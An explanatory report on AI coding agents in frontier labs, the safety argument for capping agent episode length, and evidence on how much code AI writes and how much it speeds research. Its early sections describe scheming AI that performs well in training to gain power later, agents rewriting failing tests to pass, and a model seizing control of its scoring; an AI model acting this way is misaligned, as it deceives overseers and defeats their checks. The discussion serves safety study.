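# AI coding agents in frontier labs' own research, and what capping their run length would cost

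## Coding agents, episodes and the case for keeping episodes short

A coding agent is an AI system that does software work by itself. It reads files, writes and runs code, checks the results, and continues until it finishes or something stops it. It is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. Two widely used coding agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. People call Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which owns the laboratory Google DeepMind, frontier labs because they train the most capable AI models. All three now use AI to write much of their own code.

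Some safety researchers want to limit the agents that do AI research to short stretches of work, because they worry that an AI with a long-running project has more reason, and more opportunity, to pursue hidden aims. One remedy is an episode cap, which ends or resets an agent's work after a set time, number of actions or size of task. The losses from a cap would depend on how the agents work, so this section explains that first.

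### Inside the loop

A language model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. Michael Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to do something such as run a command. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final message.

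Suppose a researcher at a lab notices a failing test in the code that feeds training data to a model, and asks an agent to find and fix the fault. The agent might work through a sequence like the one in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. It runs the tests and sees from the error that the loader returned 990 examples where the test expected 1,000. It then finds and reads the function that splits the data into batches of 30. The function throws away the last, incomplete batch, so the model writes a plan to keep it. The agent edits the line and runs the tests again. The first test passes, but a second one now fails, because another function assumed that all batches were the same size. The agent repeats the loop of searching, editing and testing. This time every test passes, and the agent writes two sentences on what it changed.

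All of that is one turn. Anthropic defines a turn as one complete response, from the user's message to the end of the model's reply, with any number of tool calls in between. For its usage statistics in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), it also counts a turn as over when the agent stops to ask a question or the user interrupts it. Turns can be very short or very long, and Bolin mentions that a single one could include hundreds of tool calls. The time a turn takes is a poor measure of how hard the work was, since the batch fix might take an agent three minutes and a person an hour.

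The researcher reads the summary and asks for one more test, to cover the case of an empty file. This starts a second turn in the same session, which is a series of turns that share one conversation. The harness sends the earlier conversation along with the new request, so the prompt includes the batch function and both edits. The prompt keeps growing with each turn, but every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text that it can process at once, including its own output. When the conversation nears that limit, the harness compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter summary, and continues from there. This loses some detail, and Anthropic warns users that instructions from early in a conversation can get lost.

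If the researcher opens a new session the next morning, the conversation starts empty. But at the start of every session, Claude Code loads the project's standing instructions and the first part of a file of notes the model saved during earlier sessions. The repaired code is also still on the disk.

An episode is the span of work that someone treats as one unit. In everyday use, it runs from a start to a reset, so the researcher's episode could be the three-minute turn, the afternoon's session, or a month of work on the data code if she keeps resuming the same conversation. In training, an episode is the span that the reward covers. A lab sets the model a task, scores the attempt, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on whether the tests pass at the end of the turn, the turn is the episode. The episode in training need not match the episode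 in use.

### What scheming requires

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training specifically to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. In the most common story, training is less likely to change the goals of a model that scores well, so the model can act on those goals once the developers' control has weakened.

Scheming is narrower than deception in general. A coding agent that rewrites a failing test to make it pass is cheating for a score, but a well-designed check can expose the cheat. A schemer would behave well on the checks its developers built to expose it.

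Carlsmith lists three conditions. The model must have situational awareness, meaning that it represents that it is a model in training and what training rewards. It must have what he calls beyond-episode goals, meaning that it cares about consequences after the episode ends. And its strategy for reaching those goals must be to score well now and gain power later. Here, "care" and "goal" are shorthand for behaviour that is well described as making and carrying out plans towards some objective. Carlsmith assumes such systems and leaves open how likely labs are to build them.

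Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at roughly 25% for models that are somewhat better than human, meet that assumption, have situational awareness and are trained with standard methods. He says the number is a gut estimate. He later stressed a further condition, that the models are trained on diverse, long-horizon tasks, which matters a good deal for episode caps.

### From long tasks to short ones

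Episode length matters mainly for the second condition. An AI that cares about nothing after the episode has nothing to gain from power that arrives later, so it has no motive to scheme. Experimental results fit this premise. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents in simulated workplaces and found that an explicit long-term goal in the instructions drove scheming more than any other factor varied, though some scheming occurred without one. The experimenters supplied the goal in that study. Long tasks are relevant to the separate question of how a model might acquire such a goal in training.

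If developers train an agent on month-long projects and score each action partly on its effects a month later, training penalises the model for ignoring those effects. Carlsmith thinks this also makes goals that outlast the month somewhat more likely. His most concrete reason is that such a model will have more practice at reasoning about distant consequences and will predict them better, so it will have more of the abilities that scheming requires. He calls his further intuitions on the point very hazy, and he recognises the counterargument that training on month-long episodes puts no direct pressure on a model to care about the following century. Such training also penalises sacrificing reward within the month, just as five-minute training penalises sacrificing reward within five minutes.

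A stronger reason for short episodes applies to models that aren't scheming. A model that wants only its reward for the current episode has little use for a slow plan if the episode lasts five minutes. If the episode lasts a month, helping to seize control of the scoring process becomes worthwhile for the model, provided this increases its reward before the month ends.

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is the natural-looking unit that developers have picked, such as a game of chess or a chat with a user. The incentivized episode is the span of time over which training actively pressures the model to optimise. Consequences within that span affect the updates, so training penalises the model for ignoring them. If a training run lasts from January to July, its incentivized episode can easily be shorter than six months but can't be longer, because later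 consequences can't affect the updates.

His illustration is a game in which each day's agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. If each day is an episode, an agent under pressure to care only about its own episode should take the point. Krueger and colleagues ran this test with simple learning agents in 2020, and a common training method did produce agents that took the point. Another method, Q-learning, sometimes produced agents that gave the points away almost 90% of the time, even though the researchers had set it to ignore reward from future days. In those cases, dividing the game into episodes did not keep the agents' incentives within a single day.

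The same mistake could happen with the batch fix. A lab might call each turn an episode and reset the conversation afterwards. But if the lab also adjusts the turn's score according to whether the code still works after three weeks of other agents' edits, the incentivized episode is at least three weeks long.

With that caveat, the third step of the argument is that short episodes with nothing carried over give a model less reason and less room for long plans. It has less reason because effort spent on a later payoff earns no reward and may lose some. It has less room because a plan has to be stored somewhere between sessions, and a reset deletes the conversation that held it. A serious cap would also have to deal with saved notes and code on the disk, which can outlast the conversation. A cap on use affects only the room for long plans, because the reason for them depends on how the lab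 trained the model. If a lab trains a model on month-long projects and then runs it for an hour at a time, the model still has whatever goals it picked up in training.

*MONA* (2025) describes a training method aimed at the first half. It splits the reward for each action into an immediate reward r^I and an approval reward r^A, which is an overseer's estimate, made at the time, of how much the action improves future prospects. Training then optimises r^I + r^A for that action alone, so later rewards don't reinforce it. In the batch example, the overseer would score each edit on how promising it looked. The model can still learn to take steps that help later, but only if the overseer can see their value. An obscure step that sets up a gain ten steps later earns no extra reward. The model can still cheat within a single step, which *MONA* treats as the easier problem.

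### Research on a short horizon

The conclusion that labs should keep AI research assistants to short horizons also depends on short-horizon assistants being able to do the research. Carlsmith argues that they can do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he points out that a field can have a long-term aim without every contributor having one, so an individual AI can work on a limited task with a near target. His examples, from an earlier report, are fairly short experiments, searching a codebase for bugs, security tests, and research papers written under supervision over short periods. The batch fix would fit easily on that list.

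He also argues that short-horizon systems can serve long-horizon projects. For example, you might want to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year, but have no idea how. An AI that cares only about your reaction to its next suggestion could still get you there, as long as you can recognise a good next step. Long-range planning still happens, but only in directions that your short-term judgement rewards.

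The argument depends heavily on that condition, and Carlsmith accepts several reasons for doubt. Some tasks may be too hard for people to check even one step at a time. Developers may lack the control over a model's goals that the scheme requires, and someone could fairly easily convert a powerful short-horizon agent into a long-horizon one. Developers who use the method may lose out to rivals who train for long horizons. Carlsmith also reports a view that rejects the premise outright, which he labels "if science then scheming". It holds that any AI capable of serious science at the level of top humans would be a schemer by default. If that is right, no short-horizon assistant that capable would be available. He leaves the arguments for this view largely unexamined but notes that they imply strong predictions about what non-scheming AIs will be unable to do.

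### Long-term aims from short tasks

The main objection to this argument, which Carlsmith takes seriously, is that a model can learn long-term goals from short tasks. A model trained to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes may learn the goal of collecting gold coins over all time, since both goals can earn much the same score. A model trained to solve maths problems in five minutes each may simply learn the goal of getting the problem solved, with no time limit. Goals do not obviously come with time limits, and a developer who wants one may have to work to add it.

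Developers often want a model trained on short episodes to consider consequences that come long after an episode ends. For example, a lab that trains a chatbot on brief conversations still wants it to refuse to help with a bomb that will go off in ten years.

The reply is that training discourages a long-term aim whenever pursuing it lowers the short-term score. If the maths model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem some time this century, it scores zero, and training makes such letters rarer. Developers can also test for long-term aims by offering the coin collector fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and then train it not to accept. This works best early on, before the model has situational awareness. After that, a model that wants coins for all time may refuse the offer because accepting would expose it.

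So the reply shows that developers can use short training tasks to penalise some long-term aims, though some such aims may still survive. Carlsmith similarly concludes that shorter-horizon training is among the fairly simple measures that may reduce the risk. The following sections examine what the labs would give up under a cap, a question that remains open regardless of how well a cap would prevent scheming.

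Capping episode length might not be ruinous even for labs where AI writes most of the code, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say it now does. The batch fix took one short turn, and many short turns can add up to a great deal of code.

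## How much of the labs' code AI writes

Companies that say AI writes 75% or 90% of their code count different things, so similar percentages can mean quite different amounts of work.

### What the percentages count

Companies keep the code for their products and experiments in a shared codebase. To change it, an engineer submits a proposed change, often called a pull request, and merges it once it has passed review. One way to measure AI's share is to calculate the fraction of lines merged in a month that a model wrote. This requires software that can trace each line to its author. Anthropic has published a figure of this kind.

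Google's announcements give the share of new code that AI generated and engineers approved. This is probably close to a share of merged code, since approval normally comes just before merging. The announcements don't specify the unit, which could be lines, characters or whole changes.

A broader count includes code that never reaches the shared codebase. For example, the researcher with the batch problem might ask an agent for a script that plots the size of every batch, look at the plot and then delete the script. Agents write a lot of throwaway code like this, so including it tends to raise AI's share.

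A company can also report the share of its code submitted by people who use an AI tool. If an engineer types 900 lines and gets 100 from an agent, all 1,000 count toward that share. The share measures how widely the tool is used, and it can reach 100% while people still type most of the code.

Some of the most widely repeated figures describe one engineer's work. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote in January 2026 that AI had written all of his code for more than two months. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had submitted 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, and no longer made even small edits by hand. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon said much the same. By June, AI had been writing all of Cherny's code for eight months, according to *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code* (Lichtenberg,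 2026). These accounts show that a productive engineer can work this way, but Cherny runs the team that builds the tool, so his habits are a poor guide to his colleagues'.

### Google's series

Google has published the longest series of roughly comparable figures. On an earnings call in October 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code (McKenna, 2024). Silicon Republic's *A quarter of Google code now generated using AI* quotes him adding that engineers then reviewed and accepted that code. The share was around 30% in 2025, according to Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026). On April 22, 2026, Pichai reported in *Cloud Next ‘26* that it was 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn.

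The share therefore tripled in eighteen months. But it covers all of Google, and most of what Google builds is not a frontier model. Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* mentions Chrome, Ads and Search among the teams that write code with the company's newest AI. The share at Google DeepMind, which researches new models, could be higher or lower than 75%. Some of the AI-written code there may also come from other companies' models. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* cites a report that some Google DeepMind employees may use Claude Code.

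The 75% also doesn't separate agents from simpler tools. It includes both accepted autocomplete suggestions and whole modules rewritten by agents. In the April post, Pichai described Google as only then shifting to "truly agentic workflows", in which engineers direct autonomous agents. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) contrasts this with the older practice of engineers giving prompts for AI to complete. Some of the 75%, perhaps a large part, probably came from that older practice. An episode cap would hardly affect that part, because an autocomplete suggestion takes only a moment.

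In October 2026 Pichai called the number "meaningless", saying that AI now deeply influences every part of the code that Google's engineers touch, as Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reported. "Influenced by AI" is a much looser standard than "generated by AI", because AI can influence a line by explaining the code around it to the person who types it. His statement therefore doesn't mean that AI now generates 100% of Google's code. Google now prefers to cite how many changes its engineers submit and how many they later have to reverse, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*.

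### Anthropic's forecast and a check on it

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's own merged code in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code.

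Six months later, in September, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) quoted one coder there that month who put it at 95%. In October Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all its code, Amodei said that it held on many teams, but not uniformly. In NPR's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), also from October, Cherny said that Claude Code wrote most of the code, but declined to give a percentage because Anthropic was still working out how to measure it.

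In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published that October, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined the forecast that AIs would be writing 90% of code. He interpreted it charitably, as a statement about Anthropic alone. The company had published no measurement, so he relied on public remarks and private conversations with its employees.

Greenblatt counted code from the kind of work that human employees do or might have done, measured mainly by what they merge. This excluded code that models produce during training and synthetic data, which AI generates for training other models. It probably also excluded scripts that someone runs only once. He included code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, such as web pages for viewing experimental results, as long as people at the company did at least some work of that sort.

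On this count he put AI's share at about 50% across Anthropic, with a minority of teams at around 90%. If he included all code that was of any use, the share was closer to 90% than to 50%, though he warned that this was hard to measure and that small choices about what to include could change it a lot. He concluded that the prediction had not come true. He expected a reasonable version of it to come true nine to fifteen months after March 2025, that is, between December 2025 and June 2026.

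Greenblatt's 50% is an outsider's estimate based on conversations that other people can't examine. It fits what Anthropic published later, since a share that rose from a few percent in early 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026 could well have been near 50% in between. His broader advice was to distrust executives' offhand percentages and ask the company for an official figure with a definition. Anthropic's public statements over the next few months supported this advice.

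### From 70% to "effectively 100%"

In the January 2026 post about his own work, Cherny also said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic. A company spokesperson told Nolan that the share was between 70% and 90%, and that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code. A few days later, on February 3, Mike Krieger, who leads the company's Labs group, told a conference that AI wrote "effectively 100%" of the code for "most products at Anthropic", according to ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself*.

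Krieger and the spokesperson could both have been right. For example, if half of a company's code is for its products, and AI writes all of that half and 50% of the rest, AI writes 75% of the company's code. Cherny's "pretty much 100%" is harder to reconcile with the spokesperson's range. The range is the better guide, because four months later Anthropic's measured figure for merged code was still only "more than 80%".

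*When AI builds itself* puts the share of Anthropic's code written by Claude at 80% for May 2026. At about the same time, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said "90%-plus" on a podcast, as Thubron reports in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines that engineers merged to production and that the company could attribute to Claude.

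Anthropic calls the 80% conservative for two reasons. Its system for attributing lines has gaps, so it fails to credit Claude with some of the lines Claude wrote. The lines it doesn't attribute to Claude also include some that conventional software generated. For example, a program can turn the description of a data format into thousands of lines of code by following fixed rules. These lines increase the total, although neither Claude nor an engineer wrote them.

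A hypothetical example shows how much AI's share of a company's code depends on which lines are counted. In one month, the company merges 100,000 lines, of which AI wrote 80,000, conventional software generated 10,000 and people typed 10,000. Its staff also use 60,000 lines of unmerged scripts, of which AI wrote 58,000 and people typed 2,000.

| What the company counts | AI's lines out of the total | AI's share |
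|---|---|---|
| All merged lines | 80,000 of 100,000 | 80% |
| Merged lines, without machine-generated code | 80,000 of 90,000 | 89% |
| Merged lines and scripts | 138,000 of 160,000 | 86% |
| Merged lines and scripts, without machine-generated code | 138,000 of 150,000 | 92% |

The company could truthfully announce either 80% or 92%. The share that AI didn't write would be a fifth of the total under the first figure and less than a twelfth under the second. Gaps in attribution would widen the range further. If the company's system failed to recognise 5,000 of the AI's merged lines, it would report 75% instead of the true 80%.

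So the spokesperson's range, Rao's "90%-plus" and the measured 80% are all compatible. By May 2026, fourteen months after Amodei made his forecast and long after its deadline of three to six months, Anthropic could confirm only that Claude wrote more than 80% of merged lines. Here too, whether the true share had reached 90% may have depended on how many machine-generated lines were in the total.

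The newest figure comes from Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic does not define "contribution" in the filing. The term could mean a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also does not specify how much of the code went into production without human edits.

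AI's measured share of code could depend heavily on whether a lab counts changes or lines. If Claude wrote nine of a day's ten changes, at 10 lines each, and an engineer wrote the tenth by hand, at 910 lines, Claude would have written 90% of the changes but only 9% of the lines. Real changes are unlikely to differ that much in length, and AI's could just as easily be the longer ones, in which case a count of changes would understate its share of lines.

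This makes it hard to tell how much the share rose between May and September. "More than 80%" could have meant 88%, and the unit may have changed. A real increase is still the most likely explanation. The phrase "contributions to its codebase" suggests that Anthropic left out unmerged scripts. If so, the September figure is based on a stricter standard than the one its leaders used when they spoke of 90%. The amount of code per engineer also grew steeply over the summer, and people probably didn't type much of the extra code.

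### OpenAI's numbers

OpenAI has disclosed less about who writes its code. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, referred to code written by "Codex users". That wording covers lines the users typed themselves as well as lines Codex wrote. If every engineer at the invented company opened the agent at least once during the month, the 12,000 lines they typed themselves would count as written by users of the tool, as would all the other code except the machine-generated lines.

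In spring 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a conference that AI was writing about 80% of the company's code, and remarked that it was hard to know what percentage AI was not writing. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* offers two interpretations: AI wrote 80% of the lines in OpenAI's codebase, or it played some part in 80% of the coding work, which would include autocomplete and drafts that people later revised. The article favours the second because of Brockman's remark. That is plausible, but he might have said the same thing if he thought AI wrote nearly everything.

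Brockman had also used the 80% figure in an interview in early April, when he said that around December 2025 models had gone from being able to do roughly 20% of typical engineering tasks to roughly 80%. The share of tasks models can do could differ a good deal from the share of code they write. A model that can do 80% of tasks might write less than 80% of the code if engineers don't always use it, or more if its code is longer than theirs. Because Brockman didn't state a unit or method for his figure for code, it is best taken as an informed estimate that AI writes most of OpenAI's code.

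A much more exact number from OpenAI measures Codex's share of AI output, not AI's share of the company's code. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use Codex inside and outside OpenAI, measuring usage in output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates. As of June 11, 2026, Codex accounted for 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI's workers generated across Codex and ChatGPT.

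That total includes only text from either of the two AI products, so it leaves out code that people typed by hand. An engineer who typed 1,000 lines and then asked Codex to explain them would score 100% on this measure, even though AI wrote none of the code. Much of the output isn't code, since OpenAI's workers also use Codex for tasks such as planning, data analysis, recruiting and sales.

Agents also produce far more text per user than chatbots do, which raises the percentage. This is clearest among people with personal accounts. Fewer than 1% of those active on either product had used Codex in the previous 28 days, yet Codex accounted for 16.5% of the group's output tokens. Because almost every active worker at OpenAI uses Codex each week, the 99.8% is good evidence that an agent has displaced the chatbot as the staff's main way of using AI for work, but it doesn't measure how much of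 the company's code they still write themselves.

### What a share of code leaves out

Although these figures differ, they support the claim that AI now writes most of the code at all three companies. Anthropic's evidence is the strongest because the company has published a measurement and explained what it covers. At least at the start of 2026, AI also wrote a much larger share of the code at these labs than it did for other programmers. Nolan cites a study published in *Science* that January, which found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions that programmers in the United States put on the code-sharing site GitHub.

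AI's share of the code reveals little about who made the decisions. Even in his original forecast, Amodei expected programmers to keep specifying the software's overall design and what it should do. He later said that a company where Claude writes 90% of the code usually needs just as many engineers. In Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude*, he describes them as editing, writing the hardest 10%, or supervising a group of models. The independent researcher Simon Willison similarly told NPR that an engineer's job is to deliver systems that solve problems, and that typing code was never the point. In the invented month, the 10,000 merged lines that people typed could contain the design of a new training method or only routine settings, and AI's share would be 80% either way.

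The share also doesn't measure how long an agent worked, which is what an episode cap would limit. AI's 80,000 merged lines could have come from 1,600 short turns of 50 lines each, with an engineer checking every turn, or from eight unattended runs of 10,000 lines each. A one-hour cap might leave the short turns untouched and cut off all the long runs.

A high share also doesn't show how much a company would lose without its agents. Redwood Research notes that AI makes it easy to generate large amounts of very low-value code, which raises AI's share far more than it raises useful output. For example, a team might still type the 10,000 lines a month it always has, while its agents add 90,000 lines of charts and web pages for viewing results. AI would write 90% of that team's code, but without the agents the team would lose only the charts and web pages. If the engineers had instead handed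 the original 10,000 lines to the agents as well, removing the agents would halt the team's main work until people started writing code again.

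## What the agents add to output

How much a lab would lose by restricting its agents depends on how much useful work they add, which nobody has measured directly. The available evidence covers the volume of code, the number of tokens the models generate, people's own estimates of how much more they get done, the time AI saves on particular tasks, and the pace of research as a whole.

A cap on run length would affect these quantities differently. Suppose a researcher has an agent rewrite a data loader in one six-hour run, and her lab then limits runs to an hour. She splits the job into six parts and spends ten minutes briefing the agent on each. The lab still merges about the same number of lines. The agent may generate more tokens than before, because in each run it has to work out again what it had established in the last. The researcher loses 50 minutes, because she writes six briefings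 instead of one. If she finds the briefings tedious, her estimate of her own productivity may fall by more than the lost time justifies. But the research slows down only if some part of it has to wait while she writes the extra briefings.

A cap on run length would most reliably reduce the time agents save. It would also reduce the amount of code written where people couldn't split the work into shorter runs or nobody was around to start the next one. It might not reduce token use at all.

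### Code per engineer

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount had been flat from 2021 to 2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, estimates that it was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 (Kwa 2026). Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

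Anthropic's October filing gives a much larger figure. According to Business Standard, the average daily volume of code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. This may not be comparable with the eightfold figure for the previous quarter, which counts merged lines, because the filing doesn't define "contribution". The two averages may also be taken over different groups of people. Kwa notes that the earlier chart divides by everyone who wrote any code in the previous twelve months, which could include a salesperson who merged one small change. If the filing counts everybody's code but divides it only by the number of engineers, the result will be higher.

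The growth rate is another reason for caution. Code per person grew by a factor of 2.3 from the last quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, and by a factor of 1.4 in the quarter after that. Going from 8 to 45 in a single quarter would require growth by a factor of 5.6.

The 45-fold figure is also hard to reconcile with Claude's share of the code, which the filing puts only at more than 90% of contributions in September. If both figures count lines, up to a tenth of the new code came from something other than Claude, which could be as much as 4.5 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. People surely aren't typing that much. Either Claude's share was well above 90%, or conventional software generated most of the rest, or the two figures use different units. Code per engineer almost certainly rose steeply over the summer, but the 8-fold and 45-fold figures shouldn't be plotted as one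 series.

### Tokens

Johnston and colleagues found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) puts the rise at 56 times for research, 32 for customer support, 27 for engineering and 13 for the legal department.

The median researcher is almost certainly not doing 56 times as much research, nor are the lawyers getting through 13 times as many contracts. Johnston and colleagues attribute the growth in token use partly to staff moving from chatbots to agents, and partly to their later use of agents for more intensive, persistent work. An agent generates tokens for every plan, tool call and failed attempt. An agent that repairs the batch function on its fifth try may use several times the tokens of one that gets it right at once, but the lab ends up with the same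 function. OpenAI also sets no limit on how much its staff use the tools, so they have little reason to use fewer tokens.

By Anthropic's figures, its internal use of Claude has grown much faster than its engineers' output. The value of that use, at the prices Anthropic charges customers, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Even if the 45 is taken at face value, code per engineer rose only about eightfold between the first and third quarters, and hiring can't account for the difference.

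### What staff estimate

Uplift is how many times more useful work a person gets done with AI than without it. The easiest way to estimate it is to ask people.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive, an uplift of 1.5. They estimated that a year earlier they had used it in 28% of their work and been 20% more productive because of it. These estimates were roughly consistent with the company's records, in which merged pull requests per engineer per day rose 67% when the engineering organisation adopted Claude Code.

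The same people estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without it, including interactive dashboards, documentation and exploratory work. Since Claude assisted with 59% of their work, these extras made up about 16% of the total. If someone's output rose from 100 units of work to 150, about 24 of those units would be extras, and the old kind of work would have grown by only about 26%. The extras have some value, but people had previously judged that they weren't worth doing by hand.

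Later estimates were higher. The document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 reported a median uplift of 2x among heavy users and a mean above 3x. Fewer than 20 people took part, and Hjalmar Wijk suspected that the numbers were inflated, in a thread that wunan reposted on the forum LessWrong. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated producing around 4 times as much with it as without AI.

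Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than 4. It suggests that many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the details of the question, and it cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. It still considers the overall claim plausible, and says a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

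The reported gain from AI depends a good deal on whether a survey asks about speed or value. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly outside the frontier labs. The median respondent said their tasks would have taken 3 times as long without AI, while three differently worded questions about the value of their work produced medians between 1.4 and 2. An agent that builds a dashboard in ten minutes instead of a day saves a researcher a lot of time, but the dashboard may add very little value.

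Anthropic tried to deal with this in its poll by asking about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys still tend to think of the tasks they did with AI, which would make their answers more a measure of speed. If so, the 4 is more comparable to METR's 3 than to its range of 1.4 to 2.

METR's survey also has weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how badly people had misjudged such gains before.

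A lab's internal survey can also bias its respondents' answers. In February 2026 Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The central question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Anthropic asked only the five people who initially gave higher answers to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that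 Anthropic had counted this as a no.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but mainly on the basis of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also objected that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a large acceleration. If AI carried out all the experiments and people only chose the direction, research could speed up greatly even if AI could not replace any researcher.

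### What outsiders have measured

METR's doubts about self-reports come from a randomised trial it ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The models of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the developers' estimate and the measured effect is harder to dismiss, because better models don't obviously make people better at judging what they would have done without AI.

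METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI shortened tasks by 18% for developers who had been in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included no effect, ranging from 38% shorter to 9% longer for the returning developers and from 15% shorter to 9% longer for the recruits.

These are probably underestimates, because by then many developers refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, the kind of task that would have raised the average speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. *Assessing heterogeneity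 in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing developers and tasks. With assumptions chosen to favour AI, it raises the overall speedup from 6% to about 20%. That is still far below what people at the labs report, though these developers weren't using the models of 2026.

A fixed task would avoid some of these problems, since participants couldn't hold back the work that suits AI best. METR has piloted this design, according to the November 30, 2026 entry in its *Notas de investigación*. Participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Because both groups used AI, the pilot can show how much a better model helps, but not how much AI helps compared with working without it.

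Another approach estimates how long finished work would have taken by hand. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) divides the estimated time without AI by the estimated time with it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, adapted the approach to OpenAI's public Codex repository. It had three AI models read each merged pull request and estimate how many hours an experienced engineer would need to produce it alone. It then added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked.

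In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of those days contained work that would have taken one person more than 24 hours unassisted. The share a year earlier was 2%, based on only two of 101 days. It was 1% or less in the second half of 2025, then rose to 5.1% at the start of 2026, around the time that code per engineer was rising fast at Anthropic.

Epoch AI treats these hours as an upper bound on time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or something simpler. The estimates also varied across the three models, and the highest for the median pull request was 2.5 times the lowest. On about three-quarters of the days, estimated output was below 12 hours, or 1.5 times an eight-hour workday. The engineers will have done other work that never reached this repository, but the pattern looks more like a minority of exceptionally productive days than a steady fourfold gain.

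### Why faster coding speeds up research by less

Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster. If that part takes up a fraction p of the original time and becomes s times faster, the speedup of the whole is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose coding is 40% of a researcher's work and becomes 10 times faster. In a 40-hour week, 16 hours of coding shrink to 1.6, while the other 24 hours stay the same. The week's work now takes 25.6 hours, which makes the researcher about 1.56 times faster overall. Even if coding took no time, the other work would still take 24 hours, so the speedup could not exceed about 1.67 times.

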